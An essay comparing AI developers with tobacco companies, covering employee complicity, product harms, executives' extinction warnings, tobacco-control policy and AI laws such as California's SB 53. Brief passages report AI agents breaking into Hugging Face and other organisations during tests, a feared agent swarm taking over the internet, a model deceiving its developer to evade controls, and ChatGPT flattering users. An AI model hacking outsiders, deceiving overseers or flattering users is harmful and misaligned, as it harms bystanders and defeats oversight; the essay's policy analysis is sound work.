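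Employees can also tell themselves that someone else would do the job. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who could take a job researching chemical and biological weapons. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will get the job and work faster. If only the consequences matter, he should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out something important, because George would be giving his own working life to a project he believes is wrong.

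An engineer who dislikes the AI race but joins a developer to work on safety is in a similar position, except that safety work may do some good in itself. That case is harder to make for an engineer who tunes a companion app to make users feel guilty about saying goodbye.

Employees have more influence when they act together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse the next year, so its engineers no longer had to build the technology, but other companies, including Palantir, took over the work for the military.

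## How far AI companies resemble cigarette companies

People compare AI companies with cigarette companies to predict how AI companies will behave, to tell investigators where to look, and to arouse disgust. The two industries need to have much more in common for some of these purposes than for others.

Using the cigarette case to predict what AI companies will do requires a closer resemblance than any other use of it. The cigarette companies hid research because publishing it would have driven away customers and led to lawsuits, so a company that faces the same consequences may do the same. A company has less reason to hide its research if it could fix the problem the research found.

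Investigators can learn from tobacco even if the industries differ a good deal. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), experts advising the state concluded from the tobacco case that the public needs to know about companies' internal risk assessments and research. If the comparison leads someone to ask an AI developer for its unpublished studies, and they contain nothing alarming, it has done little harm. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) likewise reports that researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology in ways that don't depend on similarity, for instance to work out what won't work for AI. ASH's *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026) recommends comparing how governments respond to powerful industries rather than ranking the harms.

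Abdalla and Abdalla openly admit to using readers' disgust at tobacco. Academics who read early drafts of their paper were defensive and thought peer review would protect research from company money. Once the paper brought up tobacco, readers engaged more critically. The underlying argument is sound, since medical journals had peer review too and tobacco money still caused trouble. But disgust at cigarettes would work just as well against an innocent industry, so it doesn't show that AI companies resemble cigarette companies.

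### Guest's case for a close parallel

Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist, thinks the resemblance is close. In *We've been here before!* (2026), she argues that companies have lied to sell products many times and that there is no reason to assume AI companies are different. She thinks much suggests that they are "knowingly" misleading people, and points to their funding of academics, which often goes unacknowledged, and to an old public tendency to credit computers with intelligence. She also describes how tobacco companies still benefit from science. Philip Morris International, for example, bought Vectura, which makes an inhaler for people with lung disease.

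Guest is right that a company's assurances about its own product are poor evidence. But her case for "knowingly" is weak, because honest and dishonest companies both fund universities, and Abdalla and Abdalla, whose paper she cites, say they cannot prove intent. She asks why the technology industry should be any different from the tobacco industry. One possible answer is that it sells different products and so has different reasons to lie.

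### Comparing the products

Cigarettes harm people who use them exactly as the maker intends. ASH estimates that they kill nearly two-thirds of long-term users, while WHO's figure is "up to half". About 1.2 billion people use tobacco, and roughly 5.4 million of them, or 0.45%, die from it each year. If ChatGPT killed its users at that rate, its 800 million weekly users in late 2025 would have suffered 3.6 million deaths a year, and doctors would almost certainly have noticed. The lack of visible deaths is a major difference from cigarettes, but it is not complete reassurance. A model of smoking epidemics that Medical Xpress (2023) describes begins with about 20 years in which smoking spreads quickly and causes negligible disease. ChatGPT is four years old, so a slow harm, such as damage to children's ability to learn, might not show up yet.

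AI also has much larger benefits than cigarettes. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that most people think large technology companies have done more good than harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He runs a company that sells AI, so he is not a neutral forecaster, but no cigarette executive could have made a similar case. Large benefits weaken the argument for stopping a product, but they don't excuse deception, and they may make it easier for managers to persuade themselves that they should hide a bad result.

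The evidence that AI causes harm is less settled than the evidence about cigarettes was in 1964. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 AI risks worried them most for the years up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and the centralisation of power came second, chosen by 23.5%. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk, so they agreed only mildly about what to fear most. That doesn't mean they doubted that the risks were real. But regulators of AI have dozens of questions to consider, while doctors in the 1950s could concentrate on one main question about cigarettes.

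Bystanders matter more with AI than with cigarettes. Non-smokers account for a little under a quarter of tobacco deaths, whereas many of the gravest dangers of AI would fall mainly on people who had not used the product. Some bystanders have already been affected, though mildly. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in August, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). This difference is a reason for stricter rules than those for cigarettes, because AI companies can't argue that the victims consented.

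Tracing harm to one company can be easier or harder than it was with tobacco. A lung cancer patient might have smoked five brands, while a chatbot company may have a record of every message. But Abdalla and Abdalla note that it is much easier to point to one person's death than to show that Facebook's algorithms are hurting democracy. They add that technology companies often supply a tool, such as facial recognition, that someone else uses. If a criminal downloads a model and runs it on a private computer, the model's developer may have no record of what was done with it.

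Developers can probably make AI much safer without destroying what people buy it for. Cigarette companies could not do the same with their product, because smoke causes cancer and the nicotine it delivers keeps customers buying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train models, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. If he is right, a careless developer has less excuse than a cigarette company, which could make its product safe only by giving it up. A developer also has less need to deny the danger, because it can offer to reduce it.

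AI changes much faster than cigarettes did. Doll and Hill's results remained useful for decades because later cigarettes were similar enough to the ones they studied. Developers replace AI models within months, so a model may no longer be on sale by the time a careful trial of it is finished. Developers can also correct mistakes quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the update that made ChatGPT flatter users. But a company can always say, often truthfully, that the evidence concerns an old model and that more research is needed.

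Governments have a stake in both industries. They tax cigarettes heavily, and some own all or part of a cigarette maker. The Japanese state owns about a third of Japan Tobacco, and a Chinese state monopoly is the world's largest cigarette maker. Governments' stake in AI is mostly military and strategic. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that models had become tools of "global and national strategic consequence". A government can replace tobacco revenue with another tax, but one that fears falling behind China may see no substitute for powerful AI. Its conflict of interest in regulating AI could therefore be harder to overcome than the one over tobacco.

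### Executives who warn of extinction

Cigarette executives publicly denied that their product was dangerous, while the heads of several AI companies say that theirs could kill everyone. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, along with hundreds of researchers. The one-sentence statement calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

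AI company leaders have continued to issue warnings. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on companies to slow development of more capable models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. Sam Altman agreed that development should slow, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Later that month Altman and Amodei urged world leaders to cooperate on governing AI (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*).

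The simplest explanation for the executives' warnings is that they believe them. The fear is older than their companies. ABC News reports that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans. Altman said in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and Amodei was working on AI safety in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. Neither had an AI company to protect from regulation at the time, and many of the researchers who signed the 2023 statement still don't have one.

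A developer whose chief executive has publicly predicted a disaster will also find it hard to argue in court that it could not have foreseen one. American Tobacco escaped liability in 1960 because jurors thought it could not have known that its cigarettes would cause cancer. Anthropic has also asked for rules that would bind it. Its policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require testing and let the government block unsafe models. Rogelberg (2025) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making such decisions.

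Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, sees AI executives' warnings as a strategy. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he contrasts them with the cigarette companies' meeting at the Plaza Hotel. Tobacco executives responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, talk about remote catastrophes, which makes documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and lets them claim that only the makers of these systems can control them. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of a disaster.

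Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Some executives, including Musk, called for a pause in March 2023, but none paused. He points to American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 that did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. Then in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had agreed to in the United States. Kayser-Bril says that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He concedes that the executives probably never met in secret to plan this, and that they more likely saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

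The timing is weak evidence of cause. A White House report of October 2016 mentioned the possibility of machines escaping human control, but advised that such fears should have little effect on policy at the time. The EU's final AI Act, adopted in 2024, added duties for the most capable general models but still regulated present uses such as hiring and policing, so concern about catastrophe had not replaced the other rules. When the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act in November 2025, it cited costs and competitiveness.

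*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. One step is that such talk might attract investment, which might in turn cause the distraction, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. The paper also discusses OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements, which seem designed to limit discussion of all harms. A company that wanted the public to think about extinction would have had reason to let former employees discuss it.

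*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract ordinary people from present harms. Among 10,800 American and British participants, some read five headlines about AI catastrophes, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such effect.

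Legislators have limited time for hearings, so they have to choose among risks in a way that survey participants don't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Companies can shape how legislators see a subject by repeating the same idea. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) cites research on more than fifteen hearings before one Senate committee between 2015 and 2020, in which technology executives consistently described privacy as a matter of users' control over their data. The Federal Trade Commission also adopted this idea. Companies could have shaped legislators' views of extinction risk in the same way, though the privacy example doesn't show that they did.

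Other critics accept that the fear is real but doubt that it governs what the companies do. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) similarly argues that Anthropic wants the kind of regulation it can afford. Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings keep regulation away, while these critics think they attract regulation that suits Anthropic. Both views could be partly right if companies offer rules about remote risks in place of rules about present ones.

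Internal documents would be the best way to tell these explanations apart. The tobacco papers were damning because they contradicted what the companies told the public. If AI executives give the same estimates of danger in private as in speeches, that would be good evidence of candour. A memo that recommended talking about extinction to delay rules on deepfakes would support Kayser-Bril's explanation. In some early OpenAI emails, made public through Musk's lawsuit against the company, the founders worried about who would control very powerful AI. The emails are reasonable evidence of sincerity in the 2010s, but much weaker evidence of anyone's motives in 2023.

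Lobbying is another test of whether executives mean their warnings. An executive who fears a catastrophe should support binding rules to prevent it, even expensive ones. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 fifteen months after Altman signed the extinction statement, which fits Karpf's or Kayser-Bril's account better than simple candour, unless the company objected only to the details. Anthropic's support for SB 53, which placed little burden on it, fits both candour and Karpf's view. A company would give stronger evidence of candour if it accepted a long delay while its rivals carried on, or if it also supported strict rules on present harms.

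Kayser-Bril's claim about the effect of the warnings is easier to test than his claim about motive. Researchers could compare how much time and money regulators spent on present harms before and after May 2023, both in countries where executives pressed the extinction argument and in countries where they did not. Present harms have so far remained a political issue. California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025, and several states sued OpenAI over harm to users in 2026.

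It seems more likely than not that at least some AI executives believe their own warnings, and the evidence that those warnings have crowded out other regulation is weak. But AI companies differ less from tobacco companies than the warnings suggest, because the warnings mostly concern what future models might do to humanity. When a family says a chatbot harmed their child, the company's lawyers dispute the cause, much as tobacco lawyers did. Kayser-Bril points out that experts for Meta and YouTube also called the evidence too weak when those companies were on trial over addictive design.

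### Choosing the worst case with hindsight

Tobacco is perhaps the worst known case of corporate deception about a product, and critics of AI companies chose it knowing how the case ended. Someone who wanted worries about AI to look foolish could choose a different precedent. *We've Been Here Before* (Komninou, 2026) begins with Socrates, who warns in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing will weaken memory and give people the illusion of knowledge.

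*Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency series that Guest recommends, has a similar problem because it mostly collects cases in which the warnings were right. Its 2013 volume did examine 88 supposed false alarms and judged that only four really were false alarms. That is a useful check on people who dismiss warnings, but it can't show how often warnings prove right in general, because nobody keeps a full list of forgotten warnings.

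The choice of precedent matters because guilty and innocent companies do many of the same things. Suppose that 10 of 100 accused industries are hiding a serious harm. If 90% of the guilty industries and 80% of the innocent ones fund university research, 9 guilty and 72 innocent industries fund it. An industry that funds research then has an 11% chance of being guilty, barely more than the original 10%. Now suppose that half of the guilty industries and 2% of the innocent ones have buried a damaging study. Finding a buried study would raise the chance of guilt to about 74%. These invented numbers show why Snowdon's complaint about missing control groups matters, and why a concealed result is stronger evidence of guilt than a long list of grants.

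To avoid hindsight, we can ask what a well-informed person could have known at the end of 1953. The two large patient studies pointed to a lung cancer risk in smokers roughly 7 to 14 times that of non-smokers, and cigarette tar had caused tumours in mice. But no cohort study had yet published results, and many eminent doctors were unconvinced.

That evidence was enough to conclude that cigarettes probably caused lung cancer, though not enough to be certain. An honest company would have warned its customers and paid for research that could settle the question. The cigarette companies instead told the public that there was no proof. This was wrong given the evidence they already had, so the lesson does not depend on knowing how many smokers later died.

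Little of the evidence about AI is as strong as the evidence against cigarettes was in 1953. The trials of chatbots and loneliness found small average effects, nothing like a sevenfold risk. The break-ins by AI agents are more like the mouse experiments than the patient studies, because they show directly that something dangerous can happen, but only under artificial conditions. ABC News notes that people had disabled some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The break-ins can't show how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use or how much damage they would do. Unlike the cigarette companies, the developers disclosed these results themselves.

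### A teenager's companion and a general model

The comparison with tobacco fits some AI products much better than others. A companion chatbot sold to teenagers and a general model that could help cause a disaster differ in nearly every relevant feature.

| | Companion chatbot for teenagers | General model dangerous to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in normal use | Possible, because attachment is part of the product | Rare |
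| Benefits | Company and comfort for some users | Potentially very large |
| Evidence of harm | Serious individual cases, small average effects in adults | Break-ins during tests, and forecasts of worse |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the user | Mostly other people |
| Tracing it to a company | Chat logs help, but the cause of an illness is hard to prove | Easier for a developer's own agents than for a criminal's downloaded model |
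| Safer version | Possible, but may hold users less well | Possible, at some cost in time and usefulness |
| Speed of change | Fast | Very fast |
| Government's stake | Small | Large |

The companion chatbot resembles a cigarette more closely. Its customers are young, and its maker may earn more when they find it hard to leave. Such a company has a reason not to find out how many users are dependent, or not to publish the answer. Investigators should therefore ask for the company's experiments on keeping users, including any that tested what the chatbot wrote when someone tried to say goodbye. But they should be prepared to find that most teenagers come to little harm. Companies can also restrict their products without closing. In November 2025, under pressure from lawsuits, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

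A general-purpose AI model is more like a chemical plant than a cigarette, because much of the danger falls on people who don't use it. Doll and Hill could measure the harm from smoking by counting deaths, but researchers can't use that method for a disaster that hasn't happened yet. If a model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years without one, so a decade without a disaster would be poor evidence that the risk was zero. For this kind of risk, the tobacco case is most useful for showing what to investigate, above all whether a developer's private risk estimates match its public ones.

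The incentives differ too. A tobacco executive could protect himself by not smoking, whereas an AI executive who thinks the technology might kill everyone can't avoid the danger by not using it, and so has a personal reason to be careful. But a company that moves faster keeps most of the extra profit and shares the extra danger with the rest of the world, so even a frightened executive may take more risk than the public would accept.

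## What worked against tobacco and what could carry over

The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in the mid-1960s to 9% in 2025, as Stobbe reports in *America finally crushed smoking* (2026). Progress elsewhere has been slower. The number of tobacco users worldwide fell from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024, according to PAHO's *WHO tobacco trends report* (2025). The share of adults who use tobacco fell by 27% between 2010 and 2024, but one in five adults still uses it.

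Governments raised taxes, banned smoking indoors, restricted advertising and put warnings on packs. They also tried to limit the industry's influence on science and policy. Some of these measures already have counterparts in AI law, while others would make little sense for AI.

### Taxes

Economists measure the effect of a tax by price elasticity, the percentage change in sales for each 1% rise in price. *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of population-level interventions to tackle smoking* (Akter, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of about −0.4 for cigarettes in rich countries and −0.5 in poorer ones.

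Suppose smokers buy 100 million packs a year at $8 each, of which $3 is tax. The government adds 80 cents of tax, which raises the price by 10%. At an elasticity of −0.4, sales fall by 4% to 96 million packs, while tax revenue rises from $300 million to about $365 million. Smokers buy 80 million fewer cigarettes, which prevents about 80 deaths at Robert Proctor's rate of one per million cigarettes.

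The true effect may be smaller, because traditional methods overstate how much smokers respond to price, according to a major review of the economic research quoted in Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of Tobacco Regulation* (2022). For instance, someone who starts buying packs in a cheaper state can appear in sales figures as having cut down. The review also found that in the most credible studies, taxes had little to do with whether young people started smoking. Even at half the elasticity, though, the tax in the example would prevent about 40 deaths a year and raise more money, so the blog's conclusion that taxes "don't do much to discourage smoking" goes too far.

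Poorer people smoke more and so pay more of the tax, but they may gain the most if higher prices help them quit. Many governments could still tax cigarettes more heavily. According to WHO, tax made up 67.3% of the price of a typical pack in high-income countries in 2024 and 43.5% in low-income ones. *Tobacco control policy and regulation from diverse perspectives and contexts* (Hefler, 2024) describes an estimate that tax changes between 2014 and 2020 cut world cigarette consumption by about 3%, whereas the best tax policies could have cut it by 21%.

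### Smoke-free laws, advertising bans and warnings

Researchers usually report the effects of other measures as odds ratios. The table converts these into the share of people who would smoke after each measure if 20% smoked before it. The figures for advertising bans come from a 2025 review summarised by BMJ Group, and the rest come from Akter and colleagues.

| | Studies pooled | Odds ratio for smoking | Share who smoke afterwards | Main weakness |
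|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising bans | 10 | 0.80 | 16.7% | Mostly partial bans, with few comparison groups |
| Smoke-free laws | 24 | 0.81 | 16.8% | Results varied enormously, and only studies of the first 15 months showed a fall |
| Media campaigns | 16 | 0.86 | 17.7% | Often ran alongside other measures |
| Tax rises | 11 | 0.89 | 18.2% | The effect depends on the size of the rise |

The table is a poor guide to which measure works best. None of the 476 studies that Akter and colleagues reviewed was a randomised trial, and about three-quarters simply observed what happened. Governments also tend to adopt several measures at once. Between 2000 and 2009, the share of Americans covered by smoke-free workplace laws rose from 3% to 54%, but cigarette taxes were also rising steeply and smoking was becoming less respectable, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

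Comparisons between countries may also overstate how much tobacco laws reduce smoking, because strict laws are easier to pass where fewer voters smoke. *Placing smoking prevalence in the context of tobacco control measures in Europe* reports that countries with stricter policies have fewer smokers, but the low smoking rate may partly explain the laws.

The evidence is strongest for taxes, because many studies using different methods agree. In *Evaluation of Population-Level Tobacco Control Interventions and Health Outcomes* (Akter, 2023), 35 of the 40 studies that could not be combined statistically found that people used less tobacco after a tax rise. There is also good evidence for smoke-free laws, which the paper links to less illness and death from heart and lung disease. These laws also protect bar staff from other people's smoke even if no customer quits.

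Advertising bans seem to work mainly by keeping people from starting to smoke. The 2025 review linked them to a 37% lower risk of taking up smoking but found no link with quitting. *TAPS Bans Decrease Tobacco Use* (2026), from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, gives estimates of how much bans reduce consumption, ranging from 6.3% in a study of rich countries to 28.3% for comprehensive bans in low- and middle-income countries. A company that loses one kind of advertising can spend the money on another, which may be why the American broadcast ban of 1970 had so little effect. Only 17 of the 182 parties to WHO's tobacco treaty ban every kind of promotion the treaty lists.

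Health warnings had the largest apparent effect on quitting. Across six studies, the odds of quitting were 1.86 times as high after governments introduced them. That would raise a 5% quit rate to about 9%. But Akter and colleagues found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the real effect is probably smaller.

In December 2012 Australia became the first country to require plain packaging, which replaces logos and brand colours with a standard drab design. Smoking fell by 2.2 percentage points over the three years after the change, and a 2016 government review attributed 0.55 points of that, about a quarter, to the new packs. An analysis paid for by Philip Morris found no effect on teenagers. Australia had enlarged its graphic warnings at the same time, so neither study could separate the effect of the plain design from that of the larger warnings.

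### Keeping companies away from policy

In 2008 governments adopted guidelines for Article 5.3, the tobacco treaty's clause on industry interference. Under the guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and should make those meetings public. They should refuse partnerships and voluntary codes offered in place of laws, and should not hold tobacco investments while working on tobacco policy. The guidelines base these recommendations on a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health.

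Some governments have written these rules into their own regulations. In 2010 the Philippines barred officials from unnecessary contact with tobacco companies. But compliance is patchy. In 2023 campaign groups scored 90 countries on industry interference and found that more had worsened than improved since the previous assessment. These groups are not neutral, but PAHO's *Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people* (2025) also reports a WHO warning of rising interference. The United States signed the treaty in 2004 but never ratified it, so Article 5.3 does not bind it.

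AI policy has no equivalent of Article 5.3 of the WHO's tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect tobacco-control policy from the industry's interests. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI has no such clause, and companies helped to draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Some weaker rules apply to every industry. For example, the European Commission publishes records of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists.

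Birhane and colleagues want binding rules on contact between AI companies and officials, an idea they take from tobacco research. In their survey of news articles, they found ten instances of people moving between government and industry, four of which involved officials who still owned part of a company while in office. A government could start by banning such ownership, which would not deprive it of any technical advice.

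Excluding the companies altogether would do more damage in AI than it did in tobacco. A health agency can buy cigarettes and test them in its own laboratory, but an AI regulator may need the developer's help to examine an unreleased model, and many of the people who understand such models work for developers. The tobacco guidelines also assume that the industry's interests can never be reconciled with the public's. That is plausible for cigarettes but not for a technology that most governments want people to use.

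The US Food and Drug Administration's scientific committee on tobacco includes industry representatives, but they can't vote. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to hand over evidence and answer questions, but leave the decisions to people with no stake in the companies. Company experts would still choose what to mention, so the regulator would need enough technical staff of its own to notice what was missing.

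### Refusing company money

Some universities refuse tobacco money, and some journals refuse research funded by it. In 2010, *PLOS Medicine* stopped considering papers funded by tobacco companies, and the *BMJ* followed in 2013. The University of California considered a ban, but after objections that it would restrict academic freedom, the university chose in 2007 to give tobacco grants special review instead. Nobody knows how often researchers evade such policies. Editors mostly rely on what authors tell them, and a company can pay through a foundation.

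AI research has nothing comparable. Large technology companies sponsor the main conferences on AI ethics, including the one that published Birhane and colleagues' paper. That conference suspended Google's sponsorship in 2021 after Timnit Gebru's departure from the company, but it was responding to one dispute, not applying a general rule. Even critics of the industry can find it hard to avoid technology money. Birhane's laboratory gets some of its funding from the Omidyar Group, whose founder made his fortune from eBay. The Omidyar Group's interests differ from Google's, but its funding shows how hard it would be to define which funding counts as clean.

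Disclosure is less drastic than a ban, and journals already require it, but they do not enforce it well. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than 1,000 recipients of Meta awards or fellowships on the company's research blog, but only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its funding. The comparison is rough, because some recipients may have published nothing relevant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest creating a shared database of researchers' ties to industry and retracting papers whose authors fail to declare such ties.

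Independent research also needs funding. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while federal grants for misinformation research totaled $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration. Most of Meta's spending goes to building products, but if 1% went to studying their effects, that would be $438 million in one year.

A compulsory levy could narrow the gap without letting companies choose the researchers. American tobacco companies pay about $712 million a year in fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's work on tobacco. A levy of 0.1% on an AI developer with $50 billion in revenue would raise $50 million a year. No such levy exists. The nearest equivalent is the Alignment Project, a grant programme for safety research run by the UK AI Security Institute, to which Anthropic and Amazon contribute voluntarily alongside public bodies. The programme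 puts some distance between a company and the scientists it funds, but a company can stop contributing at any time.

### Researchers' access to data

In 2025 the Trump administration eliminated the federal office that analysed American smoking rates, which left a gap in public reporting (CIDRAP, 2026). Outside researchers filled it using a national survey that the government still ran, and found that 9.9% of adults had smoked in 2024, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *U.S. smoking rate hits an all-time low*. They could not have done the same for Instagram, because Meta holds the data.

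Researchers' access to social media data has worsened in recent years. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool they used for tracking public posts, and X told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the most ambitious attempt to reverse this. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data if they are studying a serious risk to the public in the EU. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data or ask for changes on grounds such as trade secrets, which the regulator can accept or reject. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

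Researchers also have a right to access data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access, and X has challenged the fine in court. The fine suggests that the Commission is willing to enforce the law, but it doesn't show that the new route to internal data works. Bak-Coleman and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that the effectiveness of that route "remains to be seen".

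The Act was written for platforms and search engines, so whether it covers a chatbot depends on whether regulators put the chatbot in one of those categories. Chatbot data would also be more sensitive than most social media data, since people tell chatbots things they would never post. Approved researchers could analyse the records in a secure facility without taking copies away, as they already do with American census data. That would let an independent team check, for example, OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning.

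### What AI developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

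The law also bars developers from punishing employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will give developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It will also create an office to oversee developers, but it has no whistleblower section of its own.

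These rules would have helped with some of what went wrong at the tobacco companies, but not with the central problem. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Cigarettes kill their users one at a time over decades, so a product that killed as many people in the same way would not meet that definition. An AI company researcher in Victor DeNoble's position who found that a chatbot was making users dependent would get little help from SB 53. Researchers the law does protect may report a danger to officials, but they gain no right to publish.

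The incident rule is narrow too. Three of the four kinds of incident it covers require actual harm, such as a death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. The break-in at Hugging Face physically hurt nobody, so a similar event might have to be reported only if it met the fourth definition. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and an AI law could require developers to report theirs.

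The first dispute over SB 53 came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were required only for models that could also work alone for long periods. The allegation remains unproven, but it shows a weakness in the law. Companies must follow rules they wrote themselves, and they can gain a good deal from vague wording.

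### Age limits and warning labels

Nearly every country bans selling cigarettes to children, but there is little evidence that this reduces smoking. Akter and colleagues pooled seven studies of youth access laws and found an odds ratio of 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.58. The laws could have reduced smoking noticeably or done nothing. Teenagers can get cigarettes from older friends, and shops do not always check ages.

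Australia's age limit for social media took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube must take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. By mid-January 2026 the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The companies have therefore acted, but it is unclear how many children no longer have accounts, because one child may have had several and some will have opened new ones with a false age. Whether teenagers are happier or safer as a result will take years to establish.

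Age limits for chatbots are open to the same evasion. They also take away a useful tool, since a 15-year-old loses nothing of value by being kept from cigarettes but may lose help with homework if barred from chatbots. A limit on companion apps, or on sexual and romantic conversations, would therefore be easier to justify than one on chatbots in general. Any age check also means collecting personal information from adults.

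Warning labels are spreading too. From January 2027, California will require social media platforms to show young users a daily health warning, and a longer one after three hours of use. Since January 2026, the state has also required operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Such messages cost companies little, but people may learn to click past them.

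Thousands of studies support the warning on cigarettes that smoking kills. The evidence on social media and chatbots is much more mixed, so a strong warning could mislead people. It might also be unlawful. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law requiring social media warnings for young users, finding that it probably violated the companies' right to free speech. A narrower label, such as one saying that a companion app is a machine and not a therapist, would be easier to defend as both accurate and lawful.

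### The e-cigarette dispute

Distrust of tobacco companies has also made it harder to judge a less harmful product. E-cigarettes deliver nicotine without burning tobacco, and most experts think they are much less dangerous than cigarettes, though nobody knows their effects over fifty years. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, finds that they help more smokers quit than nicotine patches or gum, with about 8 to 11 in 100 people quitting compared with 6.

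WHO emphasises the danger to children instead. Etienne Krug, a WHO director quoted by PAHO, says e-cigarettes are "marketed as harm reduction but, in reality, are hooking kids on nicotine earlier". WHO estimates that at least 15 million children aged 13 to 15 vape. In the United States, teenage vaping rose sharply as Juul became popular, and the owner of Philip Morris USA bought 35% of Juul in 2018.

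Both sides can be right, because vaping can help smokers who switch and harm teenagers who would never have smoked. Suppose, with invented figures, that smoking kills 50% of long-term users and vaping kills 5%. A smoker who switches completely lowers their risk by 45 percentage points, while a teenager who takes up vaping raises theirs by 5, so one switch offsets nine new vapers. If vaping killed 20%, one switch would offset only one and a half. This calculation ignores the chance that some young vapers go on to smoke. Whether vaping does more good than harm depends on how dangerous it is and who takes it up, and neither can be judged from the seller's reputation.

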